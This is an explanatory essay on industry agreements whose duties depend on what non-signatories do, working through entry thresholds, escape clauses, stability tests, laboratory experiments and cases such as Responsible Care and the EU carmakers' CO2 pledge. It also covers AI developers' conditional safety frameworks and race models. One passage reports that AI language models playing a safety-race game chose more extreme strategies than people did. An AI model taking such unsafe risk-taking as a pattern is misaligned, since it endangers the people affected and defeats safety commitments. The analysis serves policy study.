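# Industry agreements that tie signatories' obligations to what non-signatories do

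## What it means to tie a signatory's duties to what outsiders do

Competing firms sometimes agree to do something costly that no law yet requires, such as testing a product, cutting emissions or holding back a dangerous technology. Joining such an industry agreement, or pact, is voluntary, so some competitors usually stay outside and can sell more cheaply or move faster than the members. Some pacts therefore make each member's duties depend on what outside firms do. For instance, the settlement between US states and the big cigarette makers can lower the makers' yearly payments when other cigarette firms take market share from them. Some developers of artificial intelligence have likewise reserved a right to relax their safety measures if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable measures.

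### Five firms that test and one that refuses

Six firms sell home batteries that store solar power. A few batteries have caught fire, and buyers have grown wary of all six brands. Five of the firms sign a pact to fire-test every model, which costs each of them 30 million euros a year, but the sixth refuses. The five are *signatories*, firms that have accepted the pact's duties, and the sixth is an *outsider*, a competing firm that has not signed.

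Suppose each firm that tests restores some public trust in home batteries, worth 8 million euros a year to each of the six firms, whether or not it tests. With five firms testing, each signatory gains 40 million and spends 30 million, for a net gain of 10 million. The outsider gains the same 40 million and spends nothing. It is *free riding*, which means enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without bearing the cost. Joining would cut its gain to 18 million (six times 8, less 30), so it stays out. Signatories also have an incentive to leave, because one that left while the other four kept testing would gain 32 million instead of 10 million.

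In the economics of environmental treaties, an agreement is internally stable if no member can do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider can do better by joining (*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, 2026). The battery pact is externally stable but not internally stable, because at least one member could do better by leaving.

The firms can try to repair it with a *conditional clause*, a term that makes a signatory's duty or cost depend on what other firms do, especially outsiders. Suppose the duty to test begins only once five of the six have joined. Five is then the *entry threshold*, the number of firms, or share of the market, that must join before the duties bind. If the sixth firm stays out, each of the other five is *pivotal*, meaning that its decision alone determines whether the pact takes effect or survives. A pivotal firm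 cannot free ride, because if it refuses to join there will be no testing to benefit from. It signs because it gets 10 million if it joins and nothing if it refuses.

The calculations so far leave out lost sales. Testing makes the signatories' batteries more expensive, so some buyers switch to the outsider's. This is *leakage*, business or activity that moves from signatories to outsiders because of the pact. Leakage reduces the signatories' revenue and puts more untested batteries into homes, which defeats part of the pact's purpose.

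An *escape clause* is one answer to leakage. It relaxes or ends a duty when a rival takes a specified action. The battery pact might let signatories use a shorter fire test if the outsider launches a high-capacity model without testing it at all. That launch is the *trigger*, the event that activates a conditional clause. If the pact also requires signatories to always fit an automatic cut-off switch in every battery, that requirement is the *floor*, the part of a duty that stays in force whatever rivals do.

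A *payment adjustment* is a formula that changes what signatories pay as outsiders' market share changes. Suppose the five signatories together pay 60 million euros a year into a fund for fire victims, and the payment falls by 2 percent for every percentage point of market share the outsider gains. If the outsider grows from 15 to 20 percent of sales, the payment falls by 10 percent, to 54 million euros.

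### Who gains from a refusal

Conditional clauses come in four main forms, and they share out the gains from an outsider's refusal very differently.

Under an entry threshold, what a firm gains by refusing to sign depends on whether the others can reach the required number without it. If they can, that firm gains the most, as the sixth battery maker does with its 40 million. If they cannot, no firm tests or pays, and the firm that refused is in the same position as before.

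Under an escape clause, the signatories gain once the trigger occurs, because their costs fall and they can win back customers. The outsider loses its price advantage and any other benefit it got from their restraint, while buyers and their neighbours bear the extra risk.

A payment adjustment compensates the signatories for part of what they lost through leakage, while the outsider keeps the sales it has won. The recipients of the payments, who are the fire victims in the example, bear the loss.

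In the last form, signatories withhold a benefit from outsiders. The five battery makers might each owe the other signatories access to a shared laboratory and a licence for safety patents, but owe outsiders neither. A firm that refuses to join is then at a disadvantage to the signatories. Governments can produce the same result by giving signatories tax relief. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2009) cites the British climate agreements, whose signatories got 80 percent off an energy levy, and a Danish scheme that cut the carbon tax for energy-intensive firms that signed.

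Withholding benefits from non-signatories may not be enough alone to get firms to sign. Brau and Carraro model an industry of identical firms in which some of the signatories' benefit spills over to non-signatories. When all of it spills over, no firm signs. When only part does, firms sign only if the regulator also sets a minimum number of participants, and once that minimum is met, all of them sign. Real firms differ in size and cost, so this all-or-nothing outcome is probably too simple, but the model is a reason for drafters to consider combining withheld benefits with a participation minimum.

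### Unconditional codes and laws

An unconditional code would hold the five battery makers to the same fire test whatever the sixth did, so there would be no trigger to dispute. But a signatory that was losing sales would have no remedy except to leave or quietly break the code. Delmas and Keller (2005) observe that most voluntary environmental programmes have no explicit sanction against free riding. They add, following the economist Mancur Olson, that some firms take part anyway because they benefit enough however others respond. An unconditional code therefore suits duties that gain a firm more than they cost, even if it acts alone. The fire test is not such a duty, because a firm that tested alone would spend 30 million to gain 8 million.

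AI also has voluntary codes that large companies have not signed. Ten AI companies had backed the Paris call for AI safety and security by November 2026, but Google and Meta had not. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The White House accord of September 2026 has six signatories, all American. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe it in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* as a set of voluntary commitments.

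If parliament requires the fire test by law, the sixth firm has no choice but to run it too, and free riding inside the country ends, at least where inspectors enforce the law. Leakage can continue across the border, to makers the law does not cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's rulebook for severe risks, acknowledges this advantage, naming third-party governance of all relevant developers as probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations.

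Firms often sign a pact to head off a law. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, point out that this creates its own free-rider problem. If the threatened law would cover the whole industry, each firm would prefer that the others do the work of preventing it. Once a law exists, firms cannot release one another from the duties it imposes, so a conditional clause can relax only what a firm does beyond the law. It is therefore useful to know which practices are legally required and which go further. OpenAI has one document on its legal obligations in California and the European Union and another that includes practices beyond them.

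A pact among competitors must also be lawful. Competition authorities are wary of rivals who agree to limit their activity, and Lawfare has raised the question of whether a joint pause in AI development would be lawful.

### Why firms ask for conditions

Firms defend conditional clauses on two grounds. The simpler one is fear of losing business. If a battery maker tests and its rival does not, it has higher costs and launches later, and its directors answer to shareholders. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Investors can add to the fear. Fortune (2026) described a coordinated pause as unlikely with three of the main AI developers soon to list on the stock market. Governments can share the fear too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety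 slowdown* (2026) reported that US policymakers, like the companies, worried that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.

The other reason is that restraint by a few achieves little. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that some of its safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its *When AI builds itself* adds that a pause by one firm would mainly change who is ahead.

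A drafter should keep these grounds apart because they support different clauses. Lost business justifies relief in proportion to the sales actually lost, which an accountant can check. The claim that lone restraint is futile justifies release only from duties whose benefit depends on others doing the same. A fire test protects the household that buys the tested battery even if the sixth firm tests nothing. But if the five refuse to supply cells to a careless scooter maker and the sixth supplies them, the scooters still catch fire. On this reasoning, the fire test belongs in the floor, and the refusal to supply could reasonably be subject to an escape clause. Google and Anthropic make a similar division. Google limits its claim to "certain mitigations", and Anthropic separates what it expects to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends to the whole industry.

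### The objection that the clause is an excuse

Critics say that a clause about rivals gives a firm an excuse to do what it already wanted to do. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the AI critic Gary Marcus's response that the company was "basically signaling" that nothing it said about safety was fixed, and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. The charge has some force, because a firm in a fast-moving industry can usually find a rival that is behaving badly.

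Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a company that needs to use an escape clause to go ahead has an incentive to argue that its product adds little to the risk from products rivals have already released, even when the added risk is large. The clause can then distort the safety assessment as well as the final decision.

The strength of the objection depends on who decides whether the trigger has occurred. If each battery maker may judge for itself whether the outsider's new model is dangerous enough to release it from its duty, the duty constrains the firm roughly as much as its own goodwill does. If an independent laboratory makes that finding, and signatories must publish any change they then make, the excuse is much harder to use. Anthropic similarly requires the terms of a joint pause in AI development to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates.

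If a firm makes an unconditional promise and then abandons it under pressure, the public gets no warning and nothing limits how far the firm retreats. Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its commitment to pause, but came to think that candour about such constraints was better than commitments the company would not keep. Their view is reasonable if the clause sets a minimum duty that applies whatever outsiders do, but without that minimum, candour only warns the public that the duty may disappear.

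### Three effects to test separately

A conditional clause can change what signatories do, whether outsiders join, and how much pressure signatories or governments put on those that stay out. Achieving one of these effects doesn't show that the clause has achieved the others.

Tying a signatory's duties to what outsiders do could strengthen or weaken its compliance. A battery maker that knows it will not have to test alone while a rival takes its customers may test more thoroughly and for longer. It may also start looking for conduct by outsiders that would release it from testing. The text of a pact cannot determine which happens, so someone has to check what the firms did. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, stress that even voluntary agreements need enforcement, and that enforcement costs money.

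The entry threshold in the example looks like a strong incentive to join, because it is not met if any one of the five firms stays out. But the pressure to sign depends on the others being willing to abandon the agreement. If one firm held out, the other four would still gain 2 million each by testing (four times 8, less 30), so they might well drop the threshold and carry on. A firm that foresees this can safely hold out. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, judged that the threat to abandon the agreement is not credible in the vast majority of environmental treaties, and suggested that thresholds may serve more to coordinate willing parties than to deter free riding. Resentment can also prevent agreement. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* reports experiments in which thresholds worked very well when the efficient outcome needed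 every player, but when it left room for free riders, players often blocked coalitions that would have been profitable.

Pressure on outsiders can come from people who never signed the agreement. The battery pact's payment adjustment gives the outsider no new reason to join, because the outsider loses nothing under the formula. But the fire victims' fund loses 6 million euros a year when the outsider's market share rises by five points, so the victims, and any government that backs the fund, have a reason to make the outsider pay. An escape clause can also require the company that uses it to push for regulation. According to Williams and Freund, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy provided that, if the company lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would also invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulatory action.

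## Predicting who will join and who will stay

A firm deciding whether to sign a pact compares what it would get as a signatory with what it would get as an outsider, and both depend on how many others sign. An industry slightly larger than the battery makers' shows how an entry threshold changes that comparison, and how far the prediction holds for real people and firms.

### Ten equal firms

In a simple example, ten firms of equal size can each comply with a safety duty. Complying costs a firm €5 million a year and gives each of the ten firms, including itself, a benefit worth €1 million a year. If only the k signatories comply, each signatory's net benefit is k − 5 million euros a year and each outsider's is k million.

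Without a condition, no firm signs. A firm that joins gains 1 from its own compliance and pays 5, so it loses 4 whatever the others do. All ten firms end up with 0, although each would get 5 if all complied.

Now suppose the duty binds only once six firms have signed, and exactly six have. Each signatory gets 1. If one withdraws, the duty lapses for everyone and that firm gets 0, so all six stay. The four outsiders get 6 each, and any of them would get only 2 by becoming the seventh signatory, so they stay out. Six is the lowest threshold at which signatories gain, because five signatories would only break even.

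With a threshold of ten, every firm is pivotal, so all ten sign. Each gets 5, and the industry's total gain rises from 30 to 50.

If one firm has a cost of 12 instead of 5, it would lose 2 even in a full pact (10 minus 12), so it refuses and the ten-firm pact fails. If the threshold is nine instead, the other nine sign and get 4 each, while the refuser gets 9. The nine may resent that, but bringing the refuser in would lower the industry's total by 2, since its compliance would cost 12 and be worth only 10 to the ten firms together.

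| Entry threshold | Costs | Who signs | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 5 | Nobody | – | 0 |
| Six | All 5 | Six firms | 1 | 6 |
| Ten | All 5 | All ten | 5 | – |
| Ten | Nine at 5, one at 12 | Pact fails | – | 0 |
| Nine | Nine at 5, one at 12 | The nine cheaper firms | 4 | 9 |

A successful pact is possible in the rows that show one, but it isn't guaranteed. In an equilibrium, no firm can do better by changing its own decision alone, and "nobody signs" is an equilibrium under every threshold in the table. If no other firm has signed, one signature cannot bring the count to six, let alone ten, so a firm gets 0 whether it signs or not. In the model, a firm loses nothing by signing early, since the duty costs nothing until the threshold is met. In practice, negotiating takes time and money, and a failed pact can embarrass the firms that backed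 it. A firm that doubts the others will sign may therefore not bother, so a drafter has to give each firm some reason to expect that the rest will.

### Two tests of whether a pact holds

A drafter can write the tests of internal and external stability applied to the battery pact as general formulas. S(k) is what a signatory gets when k firms sign, and O(k) is what an outsider gets. A pact of k firms is internally stable if S(k) is at least O(k − 1), and externally stable if O(k) is at least S(k + 1). Dawson and Segerson trace these tests to d'Aspremont and colleagues (1983) on cartels and Barrett (1994) on environmental agreements. They also require a pact to be profitable, so that signatories do at least as well as they would with no pact.

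Without a threshold, the ten-firm pact fails the internal test at every size, because a signatory gets k minus 5 by staying and k minus 1 by leaving, which is always 4 more. With a threshold of six, a pact of six passes both tests. A pact of seven fails the internal test, because each signatory gets 2 but could get 6 by leaving while the other six continue. The tests therefore predict that membership will settle at exactly the threshold.

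Both tests treat the rules as fixed, so they leave out the possibility that firms would keep complying with a pact that falls short of its threshold. This does not matter with a threshold of six, because five remaining firms would get nothing by carrying on. With a threshold of ten, however, nine remaining firms could get 4 each by complying anyway, so they might not abandon the pact. Experiments can test whether people give up such gains.

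### A threatened tax instead of a written threshold

A pact can have an unwritten threshold. In Dawson and Segerson's model, a regulator sets one emissions target for a whole industry and threatens to tax every firm if the industry misses it. Participating firms share the necessary cuts equally, and if the target is met, the other firms avoid the tax without cutting anything.

In their two-firm example, each firm makes a profit of 100 dollars if it emits 10 units, and loses the square of the number of units it cuts. The regulator wants total emissions down from 20 to 16. Under a tax of 4 dollars a unit, each firm would cut 2 units and have 64 dollars left after paying the tax. If both volunteer, each cuts 2 and keeps 96. If only one volunteers, it has to cut 4 and keeps 84, while the other keeps 100.

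If both firms volunteer, either could raise its payoff from 96 to 100 by dropping out, so this is not an equilibrium. Once one firm has dropped out, the other meets the whole target alone, because doing so leaves it with 84 rather than the 64 it would get under the tax. The model cannot be used to predict which firm will volunteer. With a stricter target of 12 units, a lone volunteer would get 36, the same as under the tax, so it is also an equilibrium for neither firm to volunteer.

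Dawson and Segerson prove that an industry of identical firms, however many, always has an equilibrium in which a voluntary pact meets the target. That pact contains the smallest number of firms for which participating is better than paying the tax. Any larger pact loses members, since one can leave and the others will still find it worthwhile to meet the target. Free riding should therefore be expected even when such a pact succeeds.

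The free riding makes the clean-up more expensive but does not add to pollution, because the participants make up the shortfall. In the two-firm example, profits before tax total 184 dollars under the pact and 192 under the tax, because cutting 4 units at one firm costs more than cutting 2 at each. The industry still prefers the pact because it avoids the tax payments.

In the model, each participant's duty grows with every firm that refuses to join, the reverse of an escape clause, and participants accept this only if the regulator's threat is severe. The type of threat also matters, because avoiding a tax on their remaining emissions compensates participants for the extra cuts they make in place of free riders. If the regulator threatened to impose the same cuts on each firm without that tax, only a pact of all the firms would meet the target, and none of them would gain from it.

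### Thresholds the parties choose themselves

The ten-firm example took the threshold as given, but in real negotiations the parties have to agree on it. Many environmental treaties come into force only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why countries that expect to gain from free riding would accept such a clause, which makes free riding harder. They model treaty-making as a three-stage game that determines both the threshold and the number of signatories. In equilibrium, the parties choose a binding threshold, and some but not all of them join the coalition.

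The firms in the ten-firm example might accept a threshold if they chose it before knowing which of them would end up inside the pact. Suppose each firm thinks it is equally likely to end up in any of the ten places. With a threshold of six, it has a 60 percent chance of getting 1 and a 40 percent chance of getting 6, an average of 3. With no threshold it gets 0, and with a threshold of ten it gets 5 for certain.

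A firm that is confident of staying outside would instead argue for the lower threshold, because it gets 6 under that one and 5 under the higher one. It has reason to support a pact, but a small one. When a firm argues for a modest threshold in negotiations, the others should ask whether it intends to sign. Carraro and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen by the parties may leave room for free riders, even though a binding threshold is better than none.

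### What people did in the laboratory

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested whether people form the small pacts that the stability tests predict. They ran the experiment at the University of Amsterdam with 164 participants, some of whom played a comparison game in which no pact was possible. Players stayed in the same group of four for 20 rounds. In each round, a player received 20 points to keep or put into a common pot. Each point in the pot returned 0.4 points to every group member in one version of the game and 0.65 in another.

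In the main versions, players first said whether they would commit to contributing all 20 points. The volunteers then learned how many of them there were and voted on the pact. It took effect only if every volunteer accepted it, and its members split a running cost of 2 points. Players outside the pact could contribute any amount.

At a return of 0.4, three members are enough for a pact to benefit them. If the fourth player contributes nothing, each member ends the round with about 23 points, compared with 20 if there is no pact and nobody contributes, while the free rider ends with 44. If all four join, each gets 31.5. At a return of 0.65, two members are enough. Players who cared only about their own points should therefore have settled on pacts of three at the lower return and two at the higher.

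Most pacts included all four players: 83 percent of the 95 formed at the lower return and 68 percent of the 132 formed at the higher return. Volunteers usually voted down smaller pacts. At the lower return, a pact with three volunteers passed 23 percent of the time, although all three stood to gain from it. A pact with four passed 69 percent of the time overall and 94 percent of the time in the last five rounds. At the higher return, pacts of two or three passed a little under 40 percent of the time, and pacts of four passed 91 percent of the time.

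Players seem to have intended to form large pacts rather than ending up with them by accident while aiming for small ones. Volunteers' average estimate of the chance that all four would volunteer was above 60 percent. Kosfeld and colleagues conclude that players disliked letting someone free ride and gave up points to prevent it. They note that small pacts passed more often at the higher return, when voting one down meant giving up more points, as one would expect if players were weighing fairness against money.

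The option of forming a pact helped on the whole. At the lower return, contributions averaged 10.6 points with the option and 5.0 without it. At the higher return, they averaged 14.1 and 12.4, a difference small enough to be chance. But groups that had the option at the higher return and failed to form a pact averaged 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 for groups that never had the option, though the statistical evidence for this gap is borderline.

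These results make the threshold of ten more believable for the ten-firm pact, and the threshold of nine less so. A threshold of ten relies on the threat that firms will abandon a profitable pact if it leaves a free rider outside, and people do abandon such pacts. The same reaction could prevent the nine-firm pact, in which the firm that refuses to join gets more than twice what each signatory gets.

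It is hard to say how far this carries over to companies. The Amsterdam players earned about 24 euros each and did not have to justify their choices to anyone, whereas a board that rejected a gain of 4 because a rival would get 9 might have to explain itself to shareholders. But companies, unlike the players, compete for customers, so they have a commercial reason as well as a moral one to object when a pact makes a rival richer.

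### Responsible Care, a code without conditions or sanctions

The American chemical industry appears to contradict the ten-firm model's prediction that nobody will sign an unconditional code. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, created Responsible Care, which consisted of ten principles and six codes on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed after accidents such as the one at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Jennifer Nash surveyed codes of this kind and found that they appear in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

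Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, but members' duties did not depend on how many firms joined or what outsiders did. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no level of emissions. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association. No outside body had to check the result. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one for that reason when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

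King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's releases of 246 chemicals from a federal register, weighted them by toxicity, and compared them with those of similar-sized plants in the same line of business. About 130 of the firms were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

The firms that joined were larger, more concentrated on chemicals and better known to the business students whom the researchers surveyed. They were also dirtier than comparable firms and worked in dirtier parts of the industry. This fits a simple account in which a firm joins if it has a lot to lose from the industry's bad name or needs the cover that membership gives. A company like DuPont may gain so much from a better reputation for the whole industry that it will join whatever others do.

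In King and Lenox's simplest comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their line of business. The gap was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between firms, so they are cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They are more confident that it did not make members improve faster. They also consider an alternative explanation, that members reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and the improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among firms outside the programme.

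So the contradiction with the model is smaller than it looks. In the model, a signatory pays the full cost of complying. Where nobody checks, a firm can sign and spend little, so a long list of members is weak evidence of compliance. The number of firms that join a code without sanctions is also a poor guide for drafters to how many would join an enforced one.

According to a response to the research in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a new management system had replaced the programme's old codes, and a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. King's later account, Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, says that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and that impartial checks on compliance also appear necessary.

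### Voluntary commitments in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies similar reasoning to AI. Two teams race for a prize worth far more than anything they earn on the way. At each step a team works either safely, which reduces its earnings, or unsafely, which avoids that loss and makes it 1.5 times as fast. A team that works unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

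If we ignore the small earnings along the way, the outcome depends on the probability of that disaster. Two unsafe teams reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they do better on average if the chance of disaster is below one third. A team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe does better by working safely only if the chance of disaster is above about 78 percent. Between those two figures, both teams would be better off if both were safe, but unsafe work is more rewarding and spreads as teams copy whoever is doing well.

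Han and colleagues then let the teams make a pledge to work safely, which stands only if both agree to it. If a team breaks the pledge, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A partner that punishes usually loses some speed itself. In simulations of 100 teams, the strategy that took over in the lower part of the middle range was to pledge, work safely if the rival also pledged, punish a rival that cheated, and work unsafely if there was no pledge. At higher risks teams worked safely without a pledge, and at low risks they openly declined to make one.

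The paper favours this arrangement over punishing all unsafe work because, in the model, such punishment also discourages risk-taking when the risk is low and both teams benefit from it. That conclusion depends on a narrow measure of benefit, since a disaster in the model wipes out the reckless team's winnings but doesn't harm the public. If AI accidents also hurt bystanders, risk-taking is desirable in fewer cases, and the argument against punishing all unsafe work is weaker.

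The model also offers little insight into outsiders. It has only two teams and the pledge needs both, so each team is pivotal and neither can free ride on a pact between others. Han and colleagues expect the race itself to work much the same way with more teams, but they leave commitments among several teams to future work. Punishment also has to slow the cheat a lot and the punisher only a little. When it slows both equally, some teams make the pledge and break it.

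*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) later added compensation, in a model of two firms choosing between technologies. Each firm can pay a fee to join a commitment run by a third party, under which the firm that takes the more profitable technology pays the other. The third party can reward firms that keep the agreement and penalise those that break it. The commitment still forms only if both firms join.

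Two papers from 2026 look at how players behave in a race with no pact. *Humans Are More Diverse* describes a game in which safe work moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe work by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and each unsafe choice raises the risk of losing everything at the end. The paper extends the game from two companies to several and has AI language models play it. According to its title, the models' strategies were more extreme than people's.

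*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people's choices depended on the opponent's last move and the state of the race. In a simplified model of that experiment, matching a rival's safe conduct was the only equilibrium when the maximum risk of losing everything was 90 percent. At low and intermediate risk, always working unsafely was an equilibrium. If companies behave the same way, the signatory most likely to break a pact is the one that has fallen behind, and one breach may set off others.

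### Unequal firms, hidden conduct and new entrants

Most of these models assume identical firms, but real firms rarely are. The firm with a cost of 12 was easy to handle because everyone knew its cost. When costs are uncertain, a threshold that is slightly too high does more damage than one that is slightly too low. If the drafter sets a threshold of nine and two firms turn out to have costs of 12, the pact fails altogether. If the drafter sets it at eight and only one firm has that cost, eight of the lower-cost firms sign and the ninth free rides, so the industry loses only one firm's compliance.

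A firm's size matters as well as its costs. Dawson and Segerson cite a 1997 survey by the European Environment Agency, which found that small and medium-sized firms often free ride on agreements made through trade associations. This may do little harm to the environmental result, but it can make the larger firms less willing to continue. An agreement can accommodate unequal firms by letting each state its own condition, such as "I will comply if at least seven others do". Firms with higher costs can then name higher numbers. However, a firm can exaggerate its condition to put pressure on the rest.

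Hidden conduct undermines the ten-firm result more, because an entry threshold normally counts signatures. Suppose six firms sign and one of them secretly does nothing. The threshold is still met and the duty still binds, but only five firms comply. The honest signatories get 0 each and the cheat gets 5. Because a signatory can stop complying without ending the pact, no firm's compliance is pivotal any longer.

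Inspection restores the link between signing and complying, but if it costs each signatory 1, six signatories only break even and the pact needs at least seven. McEvoy and Stranlund examine this problem for agreements between regulators and industries, including how enforcement costs affect the number of firms that take part. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes a review of 61 voluntary environmental programmes, mainly in the United States. Almost half had no monitoring requirements, and two thirds did not require participants to set environmental targets and show that they had met them. Inspectors can also report a breach that never happened, which is especially harmful if the report releases other firms from their duties.

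A new entrant can make a pact less stable by joining it. Suppose all ten firms in a market have signed under a threshold of ten, and an eleventh firm with the same costs and benefits enters. If it stays out, it gets 10 while the signatories get 5 each, and the pact holds because each of the ten is still pivotal. If it signs, every signatory gets 6, but any one of them can now leave and get 10, because the other ten still meet the threshold.

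The drafter could avoid this by requiring every firm in the industry to sign, however many there are. But then a newcomer with a cost of 12 can end the pact by entering the market, and one with ordinary costs can demand concessions before signing. The model also leaves out leakage, which makes the market more attractive to a newcomer that does not bear the cost of the duty, so a successful pact can attract an outsider that later undermines it.

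## Choosing how much of the industry must join before the pact binds

The ten-firm model counts firms, which is reasonable when all ten are the same size. In a real industry, one firm may make a third of the sales and another a hundredth. A drafter therefore has to decide what to count, how much of it the pact must cover before the duties bind, and what happens if the signatories' share later shrinks. European carmakers and the world's tanker owners made these choices very differently.

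### Firms, sales or capacity

Suppose five of six battery makers have signed a pact that takes effect once 80 percent of the industry has joined. The sixth sells cheap batteries and has just built a large factory. It takes 15 percent of the industry's revenue, but it sells 22 percent of the batteries and owns 30 percent of the production capacity. The pact takes effect if the drafter counts firms (83 percent have joined) or revenue (85 percent), but not if the drafter counts batteries sold (78 percent) or capacity (70 percent).

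The measure should follow from the pact's purpose. If the aim is fewer fires, the drafter should count batteries, because each untested one adds a risk whatever its price. If signatories mainly fear losing business, revenue is the better measure. Capacity, unlike last year's sales, indicates how quickly an outsider could take customers once testing has raised the signatories' prices. Firms are the easiest thing to count, but their number is a poor measure of how much of the industry has joined. Five tiny makers could bring the pact into force, and a merger between two signatories would lower the count even if they kept making the same batteries.

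### The carmakers' commitment of 1998

In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised the European Commission, the EU's executive, that by 2008 the new cars its members sold in the EU would emit on average 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, 25 percent less than in 1995. The members included BMW, Fiat, Renault, Volkswagen and the European arms of Ford and General Motors. The target applied to their combined average, and the official monitoring reports would not give individual companies' results. A member could therefore free ride inside the pact by lagging behind and leaving the others to make up the difference.

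Japanese and Korean carmakers were outside ACEA's commitments to cut CO2 emissions from cars. ACEA's text, annexed to the European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998), based the commitments partly on non-members being committed to "equivalent" reduction efforts for their sales in the EU.

This was much weaker than an entry threshold. The European Commission called it an assumption and welcomed the fact that ACEA "has not made its Commitment conditional on these other agreements". The target applied whether or not Japanese and Korean carmakers followed. If they did not, ACEA could seek a review in good faith. The Commission said it would agree to reopen the target only after a careful joint analysis and once both sides had exhausted every way of keeping it.

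Carmakers outside ACEA had a small share of the market. Registration figures in the European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (2005) imply that ACEA's members sold about 85 percent of new cars in 1998, while members of the Japanese association, JAMA, sold 12 percent and those of the Korean association, KAMA, just under 3 percent.

The Commission had already opened talks with JAMA when it published ACEA's text. *JAMA seeks EU nod for lower carbon dioxide cut* (The Japan Times, 1999) reported that the Commission demanded a target equivalent to ACEA's. Cordes (1999) reported that the Japanese makers reluctantly gave way in June 1999 because the EU was threatening to legislate. The Korean makers held out longer, arguing that they lacked clean technology and had only a small market share. Commission officials replied that they would consider legislation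 for the Korean makers too.

By September 1999 the Commission had terms from both JAMA and KAMA. The European Commission's *Aplicación de la estrategia comunitaria de reducción de las emisiones de CO2* (1999) explains that they accepted the same 140 grams as ACEA but had until 2009 to reach it. The Commission accepted the extra year because both started from a worse position. Japanese cars emitted between 193 and 202 grams in 1995, compared with 186 for ACEA's, so the yearly effort was roughly 4 grams for each. On that basis the Commission declared ACEA's assumption met.

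"Equivalent" could have meant the same final level, the same yearly cut or the same cost per car, and these give different targets when firms have different starting points. The Commission could choose a sensible reading because no duty depended on the answer. In a pact with a true entry threshold, a signatory that regretted joining could use the same vagueness to argue that the threshold had never been reached.

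### Why the carmakers missed the target

The final figures come from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010), and the 1995 starting points come from its 2005 report.

| Association | 1995 | 2003 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | Deadline for 140 g/km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACEA (European) | 185 | 162.5 | 157.0 | 152.3 | 145.1 | 2008 |
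| JAMA (Japanese) | 196 | 172.0 | 159.5 | 153.7 | 142.6 | 2009 |
| KAMA (Korean) | 197 | 178.7 | 161.1 | 151.5 | 141.8 | 2009 |

*Average emissions of new cars sold in the EU, in grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre.*

ACEA made about 73 percent of the promised cut and missed its target by 12 grams. The other two came within 3 grams of theirs.

Lax outsiders do not explain ACEA's failure. In a joint review of the years up to 2003, the European Commission, ACEA and JAMA agreed that the assumptions behind the two associations' commitments had held and that nothing in their environment had prevented them from meeting those commitments. ACEA had good reason to complain in that review if it thought its rivals faced weaker demands. Its members' share of registrations fell by only about one percentage point between 1998 and 2003, so there is little sign of leakage either. The review stopped at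 2003, but by ACEA's deadline in 2008 the Japanese and Korean averages were within 2 grams of ACEA's.

Other causes fit the timing better. ACEA reached its interim range for 2003 three years early and then slowed. From 2003 to 2007 its average fell by 5.5 grams in total, but it needed to fall by about 4.5 grams a year. The European Commission's *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) noted that new cars had become significantly bigger and more powerful, which offset part of the gain from better engines. Fuel-economy labels had not visibly changed what people bought, and member states had done little through car taxes.

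The commitment also had weak sanctions. The Commission could threaten a law, but only against the whole industry, and a company that did nothing faced no individual penalty. By 2005 ACEA was promising its best efforts but would no longer repeat its assurance from earlier years.

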